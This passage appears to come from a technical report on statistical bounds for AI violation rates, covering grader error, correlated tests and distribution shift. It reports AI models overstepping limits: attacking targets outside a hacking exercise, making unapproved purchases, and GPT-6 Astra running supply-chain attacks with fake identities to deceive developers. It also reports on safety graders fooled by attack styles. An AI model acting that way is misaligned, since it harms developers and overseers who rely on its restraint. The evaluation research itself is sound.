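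At that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-1.2}$, or 30%, so the result was unremarkable. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.0003%, well above the true rate, so the sample is consistent with the exact count. The mistake was to conclude from a sample without violations that there were, in their words, "no violation points in the input domain".

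Marzari and colleagues have a point about the limits of sampling. No number of clean samples shows that a violation rate is exactly zero, and anyone who needs to know where the violations are has to find some first. A tester would have needed about 2.5 million samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation in this network. That still takes little compute for a network this small, and Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is orders of magnitude faster than counting.

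### Bounds for scores and margins

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is easier to compute than Clopper–Pearson. If $\hat p$ is the share of tests that produced a violation, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's bound is a poor choice when violations are rare. After 1,000 clean tests it gives 3.9%, thirteen times the Clopper–Pearson bound, and it would need 1.5 trillion clean tests to support a claim of one in a million. The term under the root does not depend on the number of violations, so it has to be wide enough for rates near one half, where counts vary most. The two methods nearly agree at such rates. For 500 violations in 1,000 tests, Hoeffding gives 53.9% and Clopper–Pearson 52.6%. Hoeffding's bound is also more general, since it holds for the average of any score with fixed limits, such as a grader's marks between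 0 and 1.

Where a constraint has a numerical scale, the sample contains more than a count. Each test has a margin, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the whole distribution of margins at once. Let $F(t)$ be the true share of inputs with $s(x) \le t$, and $\hat F(t)$ the share in the sample. Then

$$P\left(\sup_t |\hat F(t) - F(t)| > \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

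The largest gap between the two curves is unlikely to exceed $\epsilon$. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 4.3 percentage points. On the toy network from the first section, the output exceeds 1.5 on 14% of inputs and 1.8 on about 5%. At the same confidence level, a sample of 1,000 would estimate both shares, and the share above any other limit, to within 4.3 points simultaneously. An engineer could therefore choose the safety valve after seeing the results.

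*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox built on this inequality. The toolbox measures how far each output lies inside or outside the permitted region, checks whether enough outputs comply, and works out how far the region must grow, or could shrink, to contain the required share. In one example, a small network's two outputs had to stay within a distance of 20,000 from zero on 99.9% of inputs. For an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 and a confidence of 99.9%, DKW needs 3,800,452 samples. Scenario optimisation, which moves the limit to the largest output in the sample, needs 12,510.

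Both methods confirmed that the network met the requirement, but they gave very different tighter limits, about 770 with DKW and 16,200 with scenario optimisation. The inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, so the largest of the 12,510 outputs was probably far from the rest. The limit of 770 also has a weaker guarantee because DKW allows an error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the permitted violation rate. The true share of outputs within 770 may therefore be only 99.8%.

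Scenario optimisation with a single adjustable limit uses the same calculation as the zero-violation case. The chance that the largest of $n$ outputs is below the true 99.9th percentile is $0.999^n$, which drops below 0.001 at 6,905 samples. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues require nearly twice as many because their formula also covers problems with several adjustable numbers.

### Tests that depend on one another

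All these formulas count independent tests, and an evaluation can contain far fewer of those than its headline number suggests. The commonest reason is probably repeated sampling, where an evaluator collects ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts and reports 10,000 tests. If some prompts are much more dangerous than others, answers to the same prompt tend to be violations together or compliant together. With $m$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the tests are worth about

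$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the divisor is 5.5, and 10,000 tests are worth about 1,800. If all of them were clean, the upper bound would be about 0.17% instead of 0.03%.

The correlation depends on how the elicitation probability varies between prompts. Chatbot A from the first section, which has a probability of 0.001 on every prompt, has $\rho = 0$, so all 10,000 of its answers count as independent. Chatbot B, which has a probability of 0.9 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, has $\rho = 0.9$, so its 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. A tester doesn't know in advance which kind of chatbot they have, so to be cautious they can count prompts instead of answers. If none of the 1,000 prompts produced a violation in any of its ten answers, the bound is 0.3%, whatever the correlation. A fixed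 number of answers is most informative when spread over as many prompts as possible.

This problem doesn't affect Nazeri and colleagues, because they ask about a single prompt, and fresh answers to one prompt are independent. They stop being independent if the software reuses something between answers. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) lists deterministic decoding, beam search (which develops several candidate answers side by side), shared caches and very low temperatures as possible causes of dependence. In the extreme case, a deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so a thousand tests provide no more information than one.

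Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step depends on everything earlier in the run, so standard bounds for independent samples do not apply to steps. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may break the same rule at every step up to step 50. After a hundred clean runs of 50 steps each, the defensible bound is therefore $3/100$, or 3% per run. A bound of $3/5{,}000$, or 0.06% per step, would wrongly treat the 5,000 steps as independent.

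Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that independence fails because the same instruction can lead to different plans on different occasions. That part seems mistaken. If the tester draws each task at random and starts the same agent afresh every time, the binomial model already accounts for variation between runs. The binomial model no longer holds if the agent carries memory from one run to the next, or if someone updates the underlying model partway through the tests.

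Some statistical tools can draw conclusions from the individual steps. Martingale bounds, for example, limit the average violation probability over the steps the agent actually took, even if each step's probability depends on what came before. According to Bensalem and colleagues, nobody has yet extended these tools to runs of varying length that several separate safety checks monitor at once.

### Stopping when the result looks good

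Clopper–Pearson assumes that the tester chose $n$ beforehand. Suppose a company wants to claim a rate below 0.3%. It runs 1,000 tests and makes the claim if there are no violations. If there is one, it continues to about 1,580 tests and makes the claim if there are no more. If there are two by then, it continues to about 2,100 and again makes the claim if there are no more. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is just above 0.3%. Together, the three checks have a 9.4% chance of passing it, and further checks would raise that chance.

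The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error among the looks in advance. If the first look gets an $\alpha$ of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later look half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 5%, however many looks there are. This loosens the bound moderately. A clean sample gives a bound of $3.7/n$ at the first look and $9.9/n$ at the tenth, instead of $3/n$.

*Anytime-valid* bounds generalise this, because they hold at every sample size simultaneously and the tester may stop whenever the evidence is sufficient. Mohandas uses one to decide whether a chatbot should answer a question at all. The system samples answers one at a time, up to 40, and stops as soon as the bound shows that the violation rate for that question is above or below a chosen limit. The approach is sound in principle, but the formula in the paper widens Hoeffding's bound by

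$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error, and this is slightly too narrow to hold for all $n$. At a true rate of one half, the running average is certain to stray outside it eventually. That hardly matters within 40 answers. The reported results are harder to explain. With the paper's limit of 40% and $\delta$ of 0.05, the formula cannot approve a question before the 17th answer or reject one before the 7th, yet the paper reports averages of 9.3 answers for easy questions, all approved, and 6.1 for hard ones, all rejected.

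### Many rules, and one test set used twice

A company that tests 200 rules and computes a separate 95% bound for each should expect up to ten of the bounds to be wrong. For the claim "every rule's violation rate is below its bound" to hold with 95% confidence, each bound may be wrong only 0.05/200 of the time. This adjustment, called the *Bonferroni correction*, replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 4{,}000$, so the bound for a sample with no violations rises from $3/n$ to about $8.3/n$.

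The correction adds little, since even 2,000 rules would only bring the figure to $10.6/n$, but each rule still needs many tests. To show that each of 200 rules has a violation rate under 0.1%, a company needs about 8,300 clean tests per rule, or 1.7 million in total if each rule has its own prompts. If a grader can check every answer against all 200 rules, 8,300 prompts are enough in total, but each rule's violation rate is then measured over all prompts, including the many to which the rule doesn't apply.

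Choosing the best of several candidates needs the same correction. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, study language models that read incoming requests and block attacks, so a violation is an attack that gets through. In their first procedure, a program writes 20 alternative instructions for the guard model, and they use a separate set of examples to decide which ones are safe enough. They divide the permitted error, 10% in their experiments, by 20, because the lowest measured violation rate among the 20 partly reflects luck.

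Tuning on the test set is worse than choosing from a list. Suppose a developer finds five violations in 1,000 tests, trains the model until those five prompts produce good answers, and reruns the same 1,000 tests. There are now no violations, so $3/n$ gives a bound of 0.3%. But if the model has only learned those five prompts, its violation rate on new prompts is still around 0.5%. The bound assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the sample, but here the developer used the sample to train the model. Drawing a fresh sample after every change avoids this problem.

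Fresh labelled examples cost money, so Jawad and colleagues also try reusing old ones. Their second procedure repeatedly rewrites the instructions. It computes a bound for each rewrite on the training examples and rejects the rewrite if that bound is above the target. Otherwise it checks the rewrite on the protected examples. If the results look better than the training bound, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. If not, it receives a rounded figure, and the failure counts against a fixed budget. The search ends when that budget runs out. Each check also uses up part of the permitted error. The search receives so little information about the protected examples that it cannot tailor the instructions to them.

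The tests covered two collections of attacks, two guard models and three target rates (10%, 20% and 30%). The fixed list of 20 produced an acceptable instruction in eight of the twelve cases, and the adaptive search produced one in all twelve. On new examples, every accepted instruction met its target. These targets are far higher than one in a million, and the guarantee no longer holds if the mix of attacks changes.

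### Rates too low to test

Safety engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Critical systems in airliners are usually required to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why the requirement is so strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

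In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate. They use the same binomial model, in which a program receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with probability $p$. The chance of a failure within $t$ hours is $1-(1-p)^{Kt}$. To keep this chance below $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs per second, $p$ must be below $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. A program that only just meets this limit runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel reduces the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing the limit with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

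Finding and fixing faults during the test does not overcome the method's limits. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system through its debugging. After the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 time units, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After the 130th, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes more testing time and improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to check is another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because it changes the whole model at once.

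Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing becomes feasible if a system rarely receives inputs in use but a tester can run them quickly. At one input per month in use and 0.1 seconds per test, testing would take 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. They considered this of little use for flight control, and warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. A chatbot is much closer to the exception than an autopilot is. Ten thousand copies that each finish a conversation in ten seconds would complete 3 million conversations in 50 minutes and 3 billion in five weeks, though grading them all could take much longer.

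The main reply to the pessimists is that nobody relies on testing alone, since engineers also know how a system was designed, who built it and how similar systems have performed. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

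Bayes' rule, which combines prior belief with evidence, lets us calculate how much expert judgement adds to test results. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, and has no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of belief is that the system always fails, so before testing, the chance that the next use fails is about 1%. A thousand tests without a failure rule out a system that always fails. The worst case is then a failure rate of about one in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but would still give a 37% chance of passing every test. Under that assumption, the chance that the next use fails is about 5 in a million. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put it at about 1,000 in a million after the same tests.

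Prior evidence can help a great deal if the 99% is justified. If 90% would have been more justified, the figure rises from 5 in a million to about 40 in a million, and a thousand tests provide little evidence about which expert was right. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining sources of evidence makes it possible to demonstrate higher reliability, but not ultra-high reliability. This is partly because software is often new in kind and a small change in its input can produce a large change in its output, so experience with one case is a poor guide to the next. Both are true of large neural networks, and their developers also have no readable design to base an argument on.

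## How far do the grader's mistakes distort the estimate?

Real graders miss some violations and flag some answers that comply. A grader's *sensitivity* $q$ is the probability that it flags an answer that breaks the constraint. Its *false-positive rate* $f$ is the probability that it flags an answer that complies. (Many papers report the *specificity*, $1-f$, instead.) If the true violation rate is $p$, the grader flags a share

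$$r = qp + f(1-p)$$

of all answers. Take 100,000 answers with a true rate of 0.1%, and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 compliant answers. The observed rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true one, and only 8% of the flagged answers are real violations.

Missed violations lower the estimate by a fixed proportion, here a tenth. False positives add a nearly fixed amount however rare the violations are, so they are the larger source of error at low violation rates, and misses are the larger source at high ones. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would nearly double the measured rate in a case like this one. For the grader in the example, the two errors cancel at a true rate of 9.1%, and at a true rate of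 30% the estimate is 27.7%. Raw flag rates also make differences between models look smaller. A model with a violation rate of 0.2%, twice the example's 0.1%, would have a flag rate of 1.18% compared with 1.09%.

The true rate $p$ is at most $r/q$, whatever the false positive rate, because $r$ is at least $qp$. If this grader flags nothing in 1,000 answers, the binomial upper bound of 0.3% on $r$ gives an upper bound of 0.33% on $p$. If it flags 1,089 in 100,000 answers, the upper bound on $p$ is about 1.3%, which is valid but not very useful.

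### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{q-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the correction gives $(0.01089-0.01)/(0.9-0.01) = 0.001$, which is the true rate.

That works because the example gives $q$ and $f$ exactly. A tester has to estimate them from a *calibration set*, which contains answers labelled by both people and the grader. Suppose it contains 1,000 compliant answers and the grader flags ten of them. The estimate of $f$ is 1%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson limits are 0.5% and 1.8%. Putting 0.5% into the correction gives a violation rate of about 0.7%, and 1.8% gives a negative rate. When violations are rarer than false positives, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in $f$ can be larger than the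 violation rate itself.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build an interval that includes this uncertainty. With $n$ automatically graded answers, and a calibration set of $m_0$ compliant answers and $m_1$ violations, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m_1}\right]$$

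For $n$ = 100,000, $m_0$ = 1,000 and $m_1$ = 100, the 95% interval runs from zero to 0.8%. A tester who treated $q$ and $f$ as known would report 0.03% to 0.17%. The middle term accounts for 99% of the variance, so labelling more compliant answers would narrow the interval, but grading another million answers would hardly help. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that correctly classifies 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration labels. Their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever its value. Intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

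The bootstrap is another way to carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate. It redraws the data at random thousands of times and repeats the whole calculation each time. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, does this, and so does *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.7% to 9%, so a calibration set of that size can correct a rate in the tens of percent but is almost no use for a rate of 0.1%.

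People could also use the same labels to count violations directly. If automatic grading is free and the calibration set is a random sample, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that correction has lower variance than counting only when the violation rate is at least roughly as high as the false-positive rate. For a grader that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, the violation rate must be above about 6%, and for one that is right 99% of the time, about 1%. In the running example, 50,000 human labels give a standard error of 0.05 percentage points when used for correction and 0.014 when used for counting.

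Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier instruction-following benchmark.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate $q$ and $f$ at all. The grader marks everything, people label a random sample of $m$ answers, and the tester subtracts the average difference between the two:

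$$\hat p = \hat r - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the grader flags answer $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if a person finds a violation. Suppose people label 2,000 of the 100,000 answers and find 2 violations, while the grader flags 22 of the same 2,000. The average of $\hat Y_j - Y_j$ is then 1.0%. Subtracting this from 1.09%, the share of all answers the grader flags, gives an estimate of 0.09%. This estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of those it graded.

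Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one in large samples. But both estimates are still imprecise when violations are rare. In the example, this estimate's standard error is 0.22 percentage points, three times the 0.07 that the 2,000 human labels alone would give, because every false flag in the labelled sample adds noise.

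A refinement called PPI++ lets the grader count for less:

$$\hat p = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat r_{\text{all}} - \hat r_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the violation rate people found in the labelled sample, and the bracket is the difference between the grader's flag rate on all the answers and on the labelled ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about 0.08, at which the 100,000 automatic verdicts improve the estimate as much as about 155 extra human labels would. With the same grader and a true rate of 30%, they would make 2,000 human labels as informative as about 10,800.

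A random sample of 2,000 contains about two violations, so testers who want to study the violations a grader misses usually collect a calibration set with more violations. This biases prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that it does not bias the Rogan–Gladen correction as long as the grader's error rates depend only on whether the answer is a violation, but in practice those rates seem to depend on many other things too.

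### Error rates that differ between models

Suppose models A and B both violate the constraint in 0.1% of their answers, but the grader's false-positive rate is 1.0% on A's answers and 1.2% on B's, perhaps because B writes more bluntly. A tester who corrects B's result with the error rates measured on A estimates a violation rate of 0.32% for B, and wrongly concludes that B violates the constraint about three times as often as A.

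Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in practice. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology and maths questions. Fiedler summarises a grader by $q-f$, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. In maths, the grader Gemma 4 31B had similar values on both models, 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, it had 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' biology results with one shared set of error rates favoured the wrong model, with an interval that appeared to rule out the correct ranking. Fiedler recommends calibrating separately for each model until there is evidence that the error rates match, which removes much of the saving from sharing them.

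Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and one another's answers against yes/no criteria. For two of the benchmarks, a program could check the verdicts. They divided the rate at which each grader passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed failed answers from unrelated models. In this report's terms, that is a ratio of miss rates, so a value above 1 means the grader is less sensitive to its own violations than to those of unrelated models.

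On IFEval, where criteria are as plain as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios exceeded 1, though only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio reached 20 on programming tests, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A ratio that high is possible only if the grader passes fewer than 5% of other models' failures. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. The reference was a majority vote of five model graders, so those 10 points measure disagreement with other models rather than with doctors. A vote among graders from different model families reduced the bias on IFEval but did not remove it.

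Some of this apparent self-preference may arise because a model that got a question wrong is also bad at marking answers to that question, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies in which a grader chooses between two answers. They replaced the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how often the grader still chose it. This baseline accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and around half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, chose its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, which was 22.9 percentage points above the baseline.

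Pombal and colleagues report that the effect they found persists after controlling for difficulty and grader quality. They used a different form of grading, so both results could be correct. Self-preference is probably real but smaller than the early papers suggested. It is still a reason to discount figures like the 89% that GPT-5 Thinking scored on OpenAI's suite when it graded itself.

### Error rates under attack

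Calibration sets contain mostly ordinary answers, but the violations a tester cares about are often unusual. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers raised the miss rate of common safety graders by up to 24 percentage points. Some graders passed every harmful answer when the answers were written to deceive them.

False positives are also a problem when the model is under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic grader had flagged and, by the paper's counts, found 1,437 (22%) harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). Four other safety graders, tested on a balanced subset, did little better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. On answers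 from Llama 3.1 8B, the grader JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The title slightly overstates the result. Selecting only flagged answers excludes the plain refusals, which almost any grader marks correctly, so accuracy over all the answers would be far higher. But a reported success rate is made up of flagged answers, and the graders were nearly useless on those.

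Repeated attempts make the distortion worse. If a model always refuses and the grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success". Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate in one of the study's comparisons, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mathematics. Human experts checked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted and found that the share of wrong ones rose from 28% to 49% as problems took more attempts to solve.

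### What guarantees on a grader cover

A tester can put a confidence bound on a grader's miss rate using labelled violations alone, as Jawad and colleagues did for their guard models. If a grader catches all of 299 randomly drawn violations, its sensitivity is at least 99% with 95% confidence, however rare violations are in actual use. Collecting that many at random is hard, because at a violation rate of 0.1% people would have to read about 299,000 answers. Testers therefore write violations or provoke them with attacks, and the bound then applies only to violations of that kind.

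Other guarantees concern how often the grader agrees with people. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a grader that picks the best of several answers. It first makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then names a winner only if its confidence exceeds a threshold set on human-labelled examples. Among the cases it decides, it agrees with people at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$ of the time, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate allowed in the second step. If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 10%, that is 81%. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones and the shortlist to be more reliable when confidence is higher. The experiments support the second assumption, but nobody has proved it.

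Agreement with people is a weak test of a grader when violations are rare. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 99.9% of the time.

Kotte (2026) also explains, in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, that a model that errs on a share $\mu$ of cases must decline at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of them to meet a target error rate of $\alpha$. With an error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, it must decline at least 15.6%. Kotte worked on tasks such as question answering and classification, and also moved thresholds from one dataset to another where the error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

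### Sending every flag to a person

Many teams have people review whatever the grader flags. In the running example, they would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000, discard the 999 false positives and confirm 90 violations. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the grader's false-positive rate no longer affects the result, and the confirmed rate is $qp$, or 0.09%. This figure is far more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate from a similar number of labels.

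Reviewing the 1,089 flagged answers doesn't find the ten missed violations or show whether the grader missed ten or a thousand. The corrected success rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have the same limitation, since people labelled no unflagged answers. To estimate how many violations the grader missed, reviewers must also read a random sample of unflagged answers. If a sample of 3,000 contains no violations, the violation rate among unflagged answers is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, which allows up to 99 missed violations and an overall rate of about 0.19%.

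Once people check every flag, false positives only add reading time, so it is worth making the grader stricter. A version with 99% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5,094 answers and miss one violation instead of ten.

The reviewers' sensitivity also varies. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Someone reading the unflagged answers in the example would see about one violation in 10,000. Mixing in known violations would at least show how many of those the reviewer misses.

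## Does the test sample represent the model's real use?

A measured violation rate applies to the inputs the testers drew, the model version they ran and the settings they used. Testers who treat it as a forecast of real use must assume that the deployment distribution matches the test distribution and that the settings will stay the same. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume the two distributions are equal. They warn that an evaluation can miss failures if the queries people send later are more likely to cause them than the test queries.

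Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that an estimated probability can depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Their method turns random numbers into strings of words, using the vocabulary of a second language model, and estimates how often the tested model's answer runs on far too long or keeps repeating itself. The estimates varied substantially when they changed the second model, and with it the prompts. They therefore offer their figures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

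### Two limits on the damage

Write $P_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in testing and in use, and $p(x)$ for its elicitation probability. Each violation rate is an average of $p(x)$, so the difference between them is

$$r_{\text{use}} - r_{\text{test}} = \sum_x p(x)\,[P_{\text{use}}(x) - P_{\text{test}}(x)]$$

Since $p(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when the model always violates the constraint on inputs that are more common in use and never on the others. The sum is then the *total variation distance* between the distributions:

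$$\text{TV} = \sum_{x:\,P_{\text{use}}(x) > P_{\text{test}}(x)} [P_{\text{use}}(x) - P_{\text{test}}(x)]$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the test distribution and the distribution of inputs in real use is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so the model's violation rates under them differ by at most TV.

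Another limit uses ratios. If no input is more than $M$ times as likely in use as in testing, then

$$r_{\text{use}} = \sum_x p(x)\,P_{\text{use}}(x) \le \sum_x p(x)\,M\,P_{\text{test}}(x) = M\,r_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a violation, which bounds its violation rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. All the test prompts were in English, but a tenth of real users write in other languages. If the English prompts are otherwise representative, the rate in use can be as high as

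$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 10.1\%$$

because nothing in the test rules out a violation on every prompt in another language. The total variation bound gives practically the same figure, 0.1% plus 10%. Running 3 million English tests instead would still leave the bound at about 10%. The true rate is probably far lower, but the reason for thinking so is a belief about how models carry their training over from one language to another, which these tests did not check.

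Even a little coverage tightens the ratio bound a lot. If 1% of the test prompts had been in other languages, those prompts would be ten times as common in use as in testing, so $M$ would be 10 and the ratio bound would fall to 1%. (About 30 of the 3,000 tests would be in other languages, and 30 clean tests bound the rate for that group at about 10%, or 1% of all use.) The total variation bound would improve only slightly, to 9.1%. It is the better bound when the untested inputs are very rare. If they make up one prompt in 100,000, they add only 0.001 percentage points to it, while $M$ is infinite and the ratio bound is useless.

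TV and $M$ are both hard to measure for text because few prompts occur twice. Testers can sort prompts into kinds and compare how common each kind is, but this hides differences within each kind, so both numbers come out too low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a harmful query, without trying to trick the model, can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Two sets of questions about the same crime could therefore appear to match perfectly but have very different violation rates.

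### How testing and use come apart

Last month's conversations with a model may not resemble next month's, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and the seasons as possible reasons. In the research paper behind that article, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over time. The median variation during a single model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the variation during deployment.

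A test of an agent can also be too short to catch violations that would occur later in a longer run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran several models through simulated hacking challenges and counted how often they attacked targets outside the exercise. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, and its rate of such attacks might have been higher in longer runs.

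A test environment in which every tool works would also miss the misbehaviour that tool failures cause. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent run can include hundreds of actions that depend on files, networks and other things outside the conversation, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

Hostile users choose their inputs, so the test distribution may say almost nothing about them. Chatbot B from the first section has a violation rate of only 0.009% when all 10,000 prompts are equally likely. For someone who sends only its one bad prompt, $M$ is 10,000 and the rate is 90%, exactly as high as the ratio bound allows. (A deliberate search for such prompts measures something different from a violation rate.)

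Neither bound covers changes that affect the model's answers rather than its inputs, because both assume that $p(x)$ stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example, a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, which users get by default. OpenAI tested its models with and without this policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, where a careless agent might buy something without permission or send data to the wrong person. The policy reduced the rate of such outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the policy but 2.7 times with it.

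### GPT-6 Astra and the 29.2%

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether Astra carries out *supply-chain attacks*, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried one through in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

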